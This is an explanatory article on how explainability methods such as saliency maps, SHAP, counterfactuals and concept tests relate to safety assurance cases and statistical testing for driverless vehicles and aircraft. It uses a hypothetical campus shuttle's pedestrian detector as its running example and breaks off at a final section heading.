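# Explainability in the safety assurance and certification of robots, autonomous vehicles and aircraft

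## What explanations and assurance cases are

In safety engineering, explainability is the ability of a system and its developers to explain why the system behaves as it does. The subject developed around aircraft, road vehicles and robots because these machines can injure people, and someone has to decide beforehand whether they are fit to use. For conventional software, that decision rests on reading the program and testing it against written requirements. But many newer machines contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. The motive for using them in aviation, according to *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), is that machine learning can handle tasks, such as perception in poor visibility, that conventional engineering "cannot readily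 solve".

Nobody can read a neural network the way a reviewer reads a program, so researchers have developed methods for explaining what such networks do. Safety engineers have turned to assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment.

### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries visitors around a hospital campus at up to 20 km/h. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for pedestrians, and ordinary software applies the brakes if one is in the shuttle's path.

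The shuttle is imaginary, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars on rural roads. It runs only in a simulator, and the team released both its code and its safety case (an assurance case whose property is safety). A radar detects an object ahead, and if a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. The top requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that is not one, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated ghost braking as much harder to control, since a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing about a car that stops by itself. The shuttle has no driver, so no one can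 brake for a missed pedestrian either.

Borg and colleagues then expressed the requirement as measurable targets. Among other things, the network must identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. An engineer can measure whether the network meets these targets, but cannot find a line of code that makes it meet them.

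### From requirement to code

In the shuttle's braking software, by contrast, the engineer can find the line of code. A requirement might read "apply full braking when a pedestrian is in the path and a collision is less than four seconds away". A programmer writes a function that does this and puts the requirement's identifier in a comment just above it. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that a trace is typically just a comment like this.

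Under DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities commonly accept for airborne software, developers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They then link each level to the next in both directions. The links reveal code that no requirement calls for, which may do something nobody wanted, and requirements that no code implements, which have probably been forgotten. Developers also link each requirement to its test cases and their results. A reviewer who wonders why the shuttle brakes under some condition can follow the links back to a requirement that a person wrote and defended.

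This chain breaks at the detector. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give three reasons:

- A network may have millions of parameters, and different subsets of them matter for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of a single parameter on the output.
- The parameters come from example data and not from physics or from requirements, so anyone who wants to justify a parameter has to justify the data.
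- Some networks build intermediate representations of the image that correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the problem starts with the task itself. If engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" into low-level requirements, they could program the pieces by hand. They use neural networks where such attempts have failed, so the low-level requirements are missing before training starts. Aravantinos and Diehl replace them with whatever the training software needs to produce the network: the training dataset, the network's architecture and the settings of the learning process. Developers can still trace some of this, for example by dividing "urban streets" into categories such as roundabouts and one-way streets and assigning every training image to a category. Reviewers can then see why each image is in the dataset, but not what the trained network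 does with it.

Conventional checks on testing are also less useful for neural networks. Testers of airborne software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that has not been run may hide a fault. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage of a neural network. Every image passes through much the same arithmetic, so testers can reach full coverage with one image and learn almost nothing about the network.

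Machine learning is only part of what makes an automated vehicle hard to assure. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", the standard engineering sequence from requirements down to code and back up through testing. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reply that the open world causes much of this breakdown. In their example, a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles, and the developers never specified that hidden areas might contain people. Hand-written software built to the same specification would fail too, and explaining a network's inner workings would not supply the missing requirement.

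### Kinds of explanation

An explanation here is an account, for a named audience, of why a system produced an output or how it produces outputs in general. Borg and colleagues adopt a definition that begins "Given an audience", and for SMIRK they name that audience as the person who assesses the safety argument. Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes transparency and explainability in a 2026 discussion paper as information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system.

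An interpretable model needs no separate explanation method because people can follow its structure directly. Examples are a short decision tree and a linear formula whose weights show how much each input counts. If the shuttle treated every object taller than a metre and slower than a jogger as a pedestrian, anyone could check the rule by hand and see that it fails for small children. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, do not share the view that critical decisions should use only interpretable models, because simpler models are often less powerful and might do the job worse. This is a serious objection for a pedestrian detector, since a model that is easy to understand but misses more people is unlikely to be safer.

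The alternative to an interpretable model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has been trained or has acted. For the shuttle, it might be a heat map laid over the camera image, marking the pixels that counted most towards the classification "pedestrian". Because a different procedure produces the heat map, it may not match what caused the classification, a problem that interpretable models do not have. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the model's output. For example, a map might highlight a woman at a crossing when the network responded mostly to the painted stripes. The map looks right to a person, who also noticed the woman, but it is unfaithful and hides a safety risk, because the detector may fail where there are no stripes. McDermid and colleagues warn that presenting interpretations as more rigorous and complete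 than they are leads to unjustified trust.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the shuttle braked beside the bus stop on a particular morning. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as whether the detector relies on the shape of walking legs and so might overlook people in wheelchairs. A set of local explanations amounts to a global one only if someone can argue that the chosen images represent the rest. This matters because approval is a decision about a system's general behaviour, and McDermid and colleagues report that local methods are far more common than global ones for complex models.

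They also give a medical example of what a view of the whole model can add. Two neural networks predicted whether intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. A method that scores the importance of each input showed a difference between them that the accuracy figures did not. One network placed more weight on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths, and the other placed more weight on age and gender. This raised the question of which network was safer, but the scores did not settle it, and they are only reliable if the scoring method accurately reflects how the networks use their inputs.

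None of these methods provides a justification for what the detector does. A heat map may show that the detector relies on leg shapes, but not that this is acceptable. McDermid and colleagues insist that the justification has to come from the people who chose the data and accepted the trade-offs.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a written record of such reasons, made up of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on the campus route". Evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument connects the two by breaking the claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. Wagner and Carlan (2024) note in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that these arguments are usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing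 it.

In the older approach, common in industrial machinery, a standard lists the measures that developers must apply at each level of risk. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, see two weaknesses in this approach. First, an auditor can check that the developers applied every measure, but the argument for why those measures make the system safe stays implicit, so nobody notices when a change in technology invalidates it. Second, learned models cannot meet the reliability targets. A safety function at the most demanding level is allowed to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand. A developer therefore has to argue from the whole system why a model that errs so often is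 tolerable, and an assurance case sets out that argument so that others can challenge it.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. A fragment for the shuttle's detector uses four of these symbols in five nodes and takes its miss rate from SMIRK.

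| Node | Symbol | Text | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal, a rectangle, for a claim | The detector finds pedestrians in time for the shuttle to stop | Top of the fragment |
| C1 | Context, a box with rounded sides | The campus route in daylight, at up to 20 km/h | Limits the scope of G1 |
| S1 | Strategy, a parallelogram, for a reasoning step | Argument from the miss rate on images kept out of training | Supports G1 |
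| G2 | Goal | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | Supports G1 by way of S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution, a circle, for an item of evidence | Results of the test on those images | Supports G2 |

Whoever draws these links asserts that the lower nodes are enough to establish the upper ones. The drawing proves nothing by itself, as the working group states, but it helps a critic question the argument. A critic might ask whether the test images include enough children or people in dark coats, and whether G2 establishes G1. A 7% miss rate may be harmless if the misses are scattered single images, because the next image a tenth of a second later catches the person, but it is deadly if the same person goes undetected in every image. SMIRK's requirement about sequences of five images addresses that gap, and a fuller case for the shuttle would need a similar requirement.

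An explanation could be added to the drawing as another circle. For example, the developers could offer a set of heat maps as evidence that the detector responds to people and not to painted stripes. They would then also need to argue that the maps are faithful. Researchers have published reusable argument patterns for learned components, and Borg and colleagues used one set of these patterns to organise 34 items for a single network in a deliberately tiny environment.

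### Who approves the system, and who needs the explanation

The legal route to market determines who reads an assurance case and when. In aviation, an authority such as EASA or the US Federal Aviation Administration agrees with each applicant on how to show compliance, and examines the design and the evidence before certifying the aircraft to enter service. Under type approval, the usual route for road vehicles in Europe, an authority approves a representative vehicle against set regulations, and the manufacturer then vouches that every vehicle it builds conforms to that type. Under self-certification, the American route for cars, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets federal standards, and the regulator may test it afterwards and order a recall. A self-certified shuttle could therefore carry passengers before any official has read an explanation of the detector.

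McDermid and colleagues distinguish eight groups of people with a stake in explanations, including insurers and courts. The four that matter most for the shuttle want different things. Its developer wants to know what to fix. When the detector misses a man under an umbrella, even a rough hint about the cause is useful, because the developer can retrain the network and see whether the hint was right. The certifier cannot rely on this trial and error, and must judge before deployment whether the detector will work across the whole campus in all the conditions for which the shuttle is meant. That judgement requires a global explanation or some other basis for a general claim.

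The operator, such as a supervisor watching ten shuttles from a control room, has a few seconds to decide whether to trust one shuttle at that moment or step in. A local explanation might help if it arrives in time and is short enough to use. The accident investigator has months to find out why the shuttle did not stop, which needs a local explanation, and whether others like it will also fail to stop, which needs a global one. Both explanations depend on what the shuttle recorded.

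A heat map that helps the developer may therefore be of little use to the certifier. Durand and colleagues, who work on autonomous flight, go further and argue that explanations are unnecessary for certification, because the certifier evaluates the performance of the whole system. They still see a use for explanations in development and failure analysis. McDermid and colleagues doubt that learned components will ever be assured as rigorously as conventional software, and think explainability may eventually play a larger role in assurance for that reason. The disagreement is about which of these explanations are evidence that the system is safe.

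## What testing can show and what adding to it would mean

Certifiers can rely on performance alone, as Durand and colleagues propose, only if someone observes enough of it, which takes a very long time because fatal accidents are so rare.

### The failure-free distance

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of a fatal failure in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). A tester who wants to rule out a rate as high as p needs n to be so large that a vehicle with that rate would probably have failed by then. At 95% confidence, such a vehicle has only a 5% chance of getting through the test. For any confidence level C:

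e^(−pn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence the top of that fraction is almost exactly 3, so the distance is about three divided by the failure rate.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. They would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

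This is the best case, because a single death during the test raises the distance to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Testing for more common harms takes far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to claim a rate no worse than theirs.

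The 95% here means that a vehicle at the limit would rarely produce such a good record, not that the vehicle is 95% likely to be safe. To get a probability of safety, an assessor also has to estimate, without using the test results, how likely the vehicle is to be safe.

### One failure in a billion hours

The targets in aviation are much stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit for civil transport aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. The same formula then requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

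Littlewood and Strigini consider the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That chance implies roughly 100 million flight hours over the fleet's whole working life, about a thirtieth of the hours needed to show that it met the limit. The limit formally excludes software faults, but they think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

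Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

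Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could shorten testing by running a program, repairing each fault as it appears, and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones hardly ever appear. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

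Aircraft software therefore enters service mainly on the basis of other evidence, such as the traced requirements and tests of DO-178C, and neural networks undermine that evidence.

### Driverless miles so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Three months earlier it had reported about 220.6 million. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

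| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A vehicle with no such crashes would need about 14 million miles to show that its rate is below 0.21 per million, and Waymo has driven 19 times as far. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the company publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. The comparison has gaps, such as not adjusting for time of day, but they seem unlikely to account for differences this large. It looks settled that this service has had fewer injury and serious-injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on those streets.

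The comparison with human drivers is less settled for a single city. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

It is also still unclear how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Its total is very close to 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and publishes no separate figure. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The national figure of 1.09 is also a poor comparison because it includes freeway driving, which the Waymo benchmarks exclude.

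### Updates, new places and missing detail

The formula assumes that the vehicle and its operating conditions don't change. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them up would leave too few for each release, so the current software has driven only some of the total. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that process.

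*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse it could be than the old one. The only remedy they see is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network raises the same worry, since a change meant to improve the shuttle's detector at dusk may also alter what it does at noon.

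Littlewood and Strigini add that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it operates in, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. None of Waymo's cities has appreciable snowfall, so even 271 million miles give little direct evidence about driving in snow.

A record can also lack necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. If the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Recording the type of failure is also difficult, because when the monitor brakes and nothing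 bad happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

### When evidence adds to testing

Since driving alone cannot settle the rarest and worst outcomes in time, assessors need other evidence, and they need a way to tell whether a piece of evidence counts for anything. Bayes' rule provides one. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the system is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe. For a piece of evidence E:

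odds after E = odds before E × P(E | safe) / P(E | unsafe)

P(E | safe) is the probability of obtaining the evidence E if the system is safe, and P(E | unsafe) is the probability of obtaining it if the system is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The further the ratio exceeds 1, the more strongly the evidence supports safety. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is irrelevant.

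Suppose the heat maps for the shuttle's pedestrian detector look right, and that maps look right for 95% of safe detectors and 80% of unsafe ones (these figures are invented). An assessor who starts with a belief of 0.50 that the detector is safe has odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, so the odds rise to about 1.19 and the belief to 1.19/2.19, or about 0.54. The assessor learns almost nothing from the maps, because most unsafe detectors also produce maps that look right. If only 10% of unsafe detectors did so, the same maps would raise the belief to about 0.90.

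A bad result is more informative in this example. Maps look wrong for 5% of safe detectors and 20% of unsafe ones, and this ratio of one quarter lowers the belief that the detector is safe from 0.50 to 0.20. The check can therefore give a developer a useful warning, even though passing it gives a certifier very little reassurance.

More heat maps may not help much. Ten independent checks with a ratio of 1.19 each would raise the belief to about 0.85, but ten heat maps from one method applied to one network are not independent, because if the method is unfaithful, all ten may be misleading in the same way.

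For an explanation to *add* to testing, it has to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones among those that have already passed the tests. If T stands for the test results, the condition is:

P(E | safe, T) / P(E | unsafe, T) > 1

Suppose saliency maps can show that a pedestrian detector responds to the painted stripes of a crossing instead of to people. If the test images included many pedestrians away from crossings, the detector would already have failed, and the maps would only confirm a known fault. The maps could reveal something new if every test image showed a crossing, because the detector could then pass. The most important number is how often an unsafe system that passed its tests would still yield a reassuring explanation. Experiments with deliberately faulty models can help estimate it.

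### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. One of the researchers behind an alternative method objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, that "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions". The researcher thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what people could already claim about the car's safety.

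Bayesian inference about a system's failure rate normally requires a full prior distribution, which states how much belief the assessor gives to every possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors can defend one. When a test has produced no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, so an arbitrary choice can make the result unjustifiably optimistic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds the prior consistent with it that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

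Suppose the claim is again that the death rate is no higher than p, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the developer aimed for a tenth of that. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The assessor gives a probability θ that the death rate is at most p/10, and commits to nothing else.
2. The method places all of θ at exactly p/10. This is the least favourable position allowed, since a car with a lower rate would be more likely to complete the test without a death.
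3. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p. The claim is false there, but only barely, so these cars are the unsafe ones most likely to get through the test.
4. After n miles without a death, the weight on the first group is θe^(−pn/10) and the weight on the second is (1 − θ)e^(−pn).
5. For a 95% probability that the claim is true, the first weight must be 19 times the second:

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(0.9pn) = 19, so n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / 0.9p

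With θ = 0.9, the numerator is 2.944 − 2.197 = 0.747 and the denominator is 0.9 × 1.09 per 100 million, which gives about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. With θ = 0.5, the second logarithm is zero and the result is about 300 million miles, so there is no saving. The method saves miles only when θ exceeds about 0.56. Zhao and colleagues assume a more ambitious goal, a hundredth of the human death rate, and get 69 million miles for θ = 0.9 and 476 million for θ = 0.1.

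Most of the conclusion at θ = 0.9 comes from the prior belief. The prior odds are 9 to 1, and the 76 million miles raise them to 19 to 1, a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. The method can also require more miles than the classical calculation. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 deaths, a claim to be 20% safer than human drivers would take about 79 billion miles with their method and θ = 0.9, against about 5 billion in the classical calculation. That many deaths are strong evidence that the car never met its goal, so the favourable prior then has little effect.

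The method also applies to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that the old version met the goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

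### What could justify a prior of 0.9

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at earlier systems that passed similar checks, finding what fraction proved as safe as their developers hoped over long use, and then reducing that fraction somewhat to be prudent. This history does not yet exist for driverless cars. Showing that even one earlier system had a death rate of p/10 would take about 2.7 billion miles without a death, ten times Waymo's total mileage.

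They also suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle and uses no machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem with conventional methods, which have a longer track record. This reasonably supports a high θ if the subsystem can recognise the danger by itself. The shuttle's braking software cannot, because it brakes for a pedestrian only when the neural network has detected one. A separate monitor that stopped for any solid object in the path would support a higher θ, though it would also stop for objects such as litter bins.

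Simulation can also raise θ, to the extent that the simulator can be trusted, and an explanation would enter the calculation in the same way. If the invented ratio of 1.19 for heat maps applied to the safety of the whole vehicle, which is a generous assumption, it would raise θ from 0.50 to 0.54 and cut the required distance from 300 million miles to about 283 million. That would be a useful saving for a cheap check, but it depends entirely on the assumption that unsafe systems produce maps that look right 80% of the time. If they did so 95% of the time, as safe systems do, the maps would provide no evidence of safety to justify cutting 17 million miles of testing.

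## How explanations are computed and checked

How often an unsafe detector gets a reassuring explanation depends on what the explanation method calculates. Two methods can produce similar pictures from the same image while calculating different things.

### Heat maps from gradients

Suppose the shuttle's detector takes a camera image and returns a pedestrian score between 0 and 1. The simplest heat map plots the gradient of that score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines the gradient as how much a small change in each input would change the prediction. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so the map takes very little computation.

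The gradient map shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to, but these may not be the pixels that produced the score. When an image contains overwhelming evidence of a pedestrian, the score levels off near 1. A small change to the pedestrian's legs then barely changes the score, so the gradient there is near zero even if the network relied on the legs.

Integrated Gradients is meant to fix this. The engineer chooses a baseline image b that represents the absence of any features, often plain black, and blends it step by step into the real image x. The method averages the gradient along the way:

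attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂score/∂xᵢ from b to x

The attributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores, so the method accounts for the whole score and not just its sensitivity to small changes. But the first factor is zero wherever a pixel equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get zero attribution however the network uses them, and the map cannot highlight a pedestrian's black coat.

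Grad-CAM gives a coarser picture. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a low-resolution grid for each visual pattern the network has learned, showing where the pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each grid by its effect on the pedestrian score, adds the grids together and stretches the sum over the photograph. This produces a blurred patch over roughly the part of the image that supported "pedestrian". If the patch covers both a woman and the painted stripes under her feet, an engineer cannot tell which of them mattered.

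### Dividing the score between features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, treats the features of an input as the players and the model's score as the proceeds. The attribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the amount feature i adds to the score when it joins S. The first bracket weights these amounts so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

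Suppose an engineer treats an image of a woman on a crosswalk as having two features, her body shape and the crosswalk marking. The detector's score is 0 with neither feature, 0.3 with the body shape alone, 0.5 with the marking alone and 0.9 with both.

- If the engineer adds the body shape first, it contributes 0.3 and the marking then contributes 0.6.
- If the engineer adds the marking first, it contributes 0.5 and the body shape then contributes 0.4.

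The averages are 0.35 for the body shape and 0.55 for the marking, which add up to 0.9. In this image, the painted marking contributed more to the score than the woman's body shape did, which is a good reason to distrust the detector.

The attributions do not show how the detector would behave if the marking were missing. Three quite different detectors have the same attributions:

| Detector | Body shape only | Marking only | Both | Attributions |
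|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 and 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 and 0.55 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 and 0.55 |

If the shuttle brakes at scores of 0.6 or more, detectors A and B miss the woman when she crosses away from the marking. Detector C detects her there, but it also makes the shuttle brake at empty crossings. The original scores distinguish the three detectors, and the engineer had to collect them to calculate the attributions.

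The attributions do not show whether people on the campus keep to the crossings, whether the paint will wear off, or why the detector came to depend on the marking. One likely reason for this dependence is that most pedestrians in the training images were on crossings.

Somebody has to choose how to divide a real image into features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that these may be groups of pixels. Twenty groups give more than a million combinations, so SHAP software estimates the Shapley values from a sample. Somebody also has to decide what replaces the features left out of a combination, and that choice can change the attributions.

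### Counterfactuals and concepts

To produce a counterfactual explanation, an algorithm searches for a small change to an image that would reverse the detector's decision. If the detector missed a man under an umbrella, the result might be the same photograph without the umbrella, which the detector classifies correctly. A counterfactual is easier to verify than a heat map because anyone can run the altered image through the detector and see whether the decision changes.

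Many changes can reverse a decision, and the smallest is often useless as an explanation. McDermid and colleagues point out that noise too faint for people to notice can make an image classifier fail. Developers therefore restrict the search to changes that look natural, so the explanation depends partly on which changes they allow. The explanation also shows only one way to reverse the decision. For example, a detector may have missed a man because of an umbrella and rain together, and removing either might have been enough for it to detect him.

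Concept-based methods test whether a network uses a concept that a person has chosen, such as "wheelchair" in a pedestrian detector. In the version that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, the engineer collects images with and without wheelchairs and records the network's internal activations for each. A simple classifier finds the direction in those activations that separates the two sets. The engineer then measures the share of images in which a small step in that direction raises the pedestrian score.

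Because the result covers many images, it comes closer to the global explanation a certifier needs, but it covers only the concepts someone thought to test. The example images can also mislead. If all the wheelchairs were photographed in hospital corridors, the direction may represent corridors rather than wheelchairs.

### Why a ranking is not a causal chain

Suppose the detector finds 95% of pedestrians at marked crossings at night and 80% elsewhere. If the campus has street lamps only at its crossings, the lighting may explain the whole difference, in which case painting more crossings on unlit roads would not improve detection. The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates causal questions into three levels, and information from a lower level is not in general enough to answer a question from a higher one.

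| Level | Question about the shuttle | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often does the detector find people at marked crossings? | Records of what happened |
| Intervention | How often would it find them if a crew painted stripes on an unlit road? | An experiment, or a causal model |
| Counterfactual | It missed a woman last night. Would it have found her if there had been stripes? | A causal model fitted to last night's conditions |

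A structural causal model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with an equation that gives the value of each variable in terms of its direct causes. For the shuttle, a low sun might cause glare, which reduces contrast. The reduced contrast lowers the pedestrian score, so the brakes stay off. Engineers can draw the arrows from their own knowledge or infer them from data with an algorithm. To predict the effect of an intervention, they set one variable to a chosen value, remove the arrows leading into it and recalculate everything downstream.

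A SHAP ranking might list contrast first, glare second and the sun's height third. It cannot show whether glare reduces contrast or whether the low sun causes both. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) argues that no improvement to SHAP can turn its ranking into a causal chain, and places SHAP at the level of association. This is right for questions about the road, but it seems too strict for questions about the network alone, because erasing the stripes from an image and running the detector again is an intervention on the network's input.

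Priyadershi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA also tried these methods on one of the company's driving models. They took 1,996 recorded driving clips and altered the images in seven ways, including fog, rain, darkness and excess brightness. They then trained a second model to predict how far each alteration would shift the planned path, and used SHAP to explain its predictions. In one case, extra brightness shifted the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth. The second model explained only about 12% of the variation in the path, so the poor ranking may be due as much to that model as to SHAP.

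The structural causal model also performed poorly. At the strictest statistical threshold, it linked only three of the seven alterations to a change in the path, and a looser threshold added a fourth, fog. When the team tried to identify the alteration from its downstream effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common alteration would have been right 30.8% of the time. A simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips showed an effect for all seven. This comparison is an experiment because the team applied the alterations to the same clips themselves, so it directly measures the effect of intervening, although Priyadershi and colleagues class it as correlational. Where engineers can alter the input, a simple experiment may be more reliable than either method.

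### Scrambling the network

People can check only indirectly whether an explanation is faithful, because they do not know the true cause of the output to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random.

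After the team randomised several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline. But the pattern of positive and negative attributions no longer bore any resemblance to the original, so a person comparing the pictures by eye could miss a change that was obvious from the numbers.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of these labels. The networks could only guess on new images, yet the Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten digit still gave positive weight to most of the digit. The team noticed that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. A map that traces a pedestrian may therefore look the same whether or not the network has learned anything about pedestrians,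 in which case its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would be no evidence of safety.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight test on three networks that, like the shuttle's detector, locate objects in images. They applied four explanation methods to 15 images and scored by eye how much the maps changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method, while Faster R-CNN scored 5 with Integrated Gradients but only 1 with Guided Backpropagation.

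The sample is small and the scoring is subjective, but Guided Backpropagation did better on EfficientDet-D0 for a clear reason. It differs from a plain gradient only at ReLUs, a common kind of network unit, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on that network. A method can therefore pass on one network and fail on another, and the shuttle's developers would have to repeat the test on their own detector.

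The test's result also depends on the choice of images. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a reply to the original study in which other researchers used images containing several objects or parts of objects, and Guided Backpropagation passed. A misleading map can also pass easily, because a map that depends on the weights may still misrepresent what they do.

### Deleting what the map highlights

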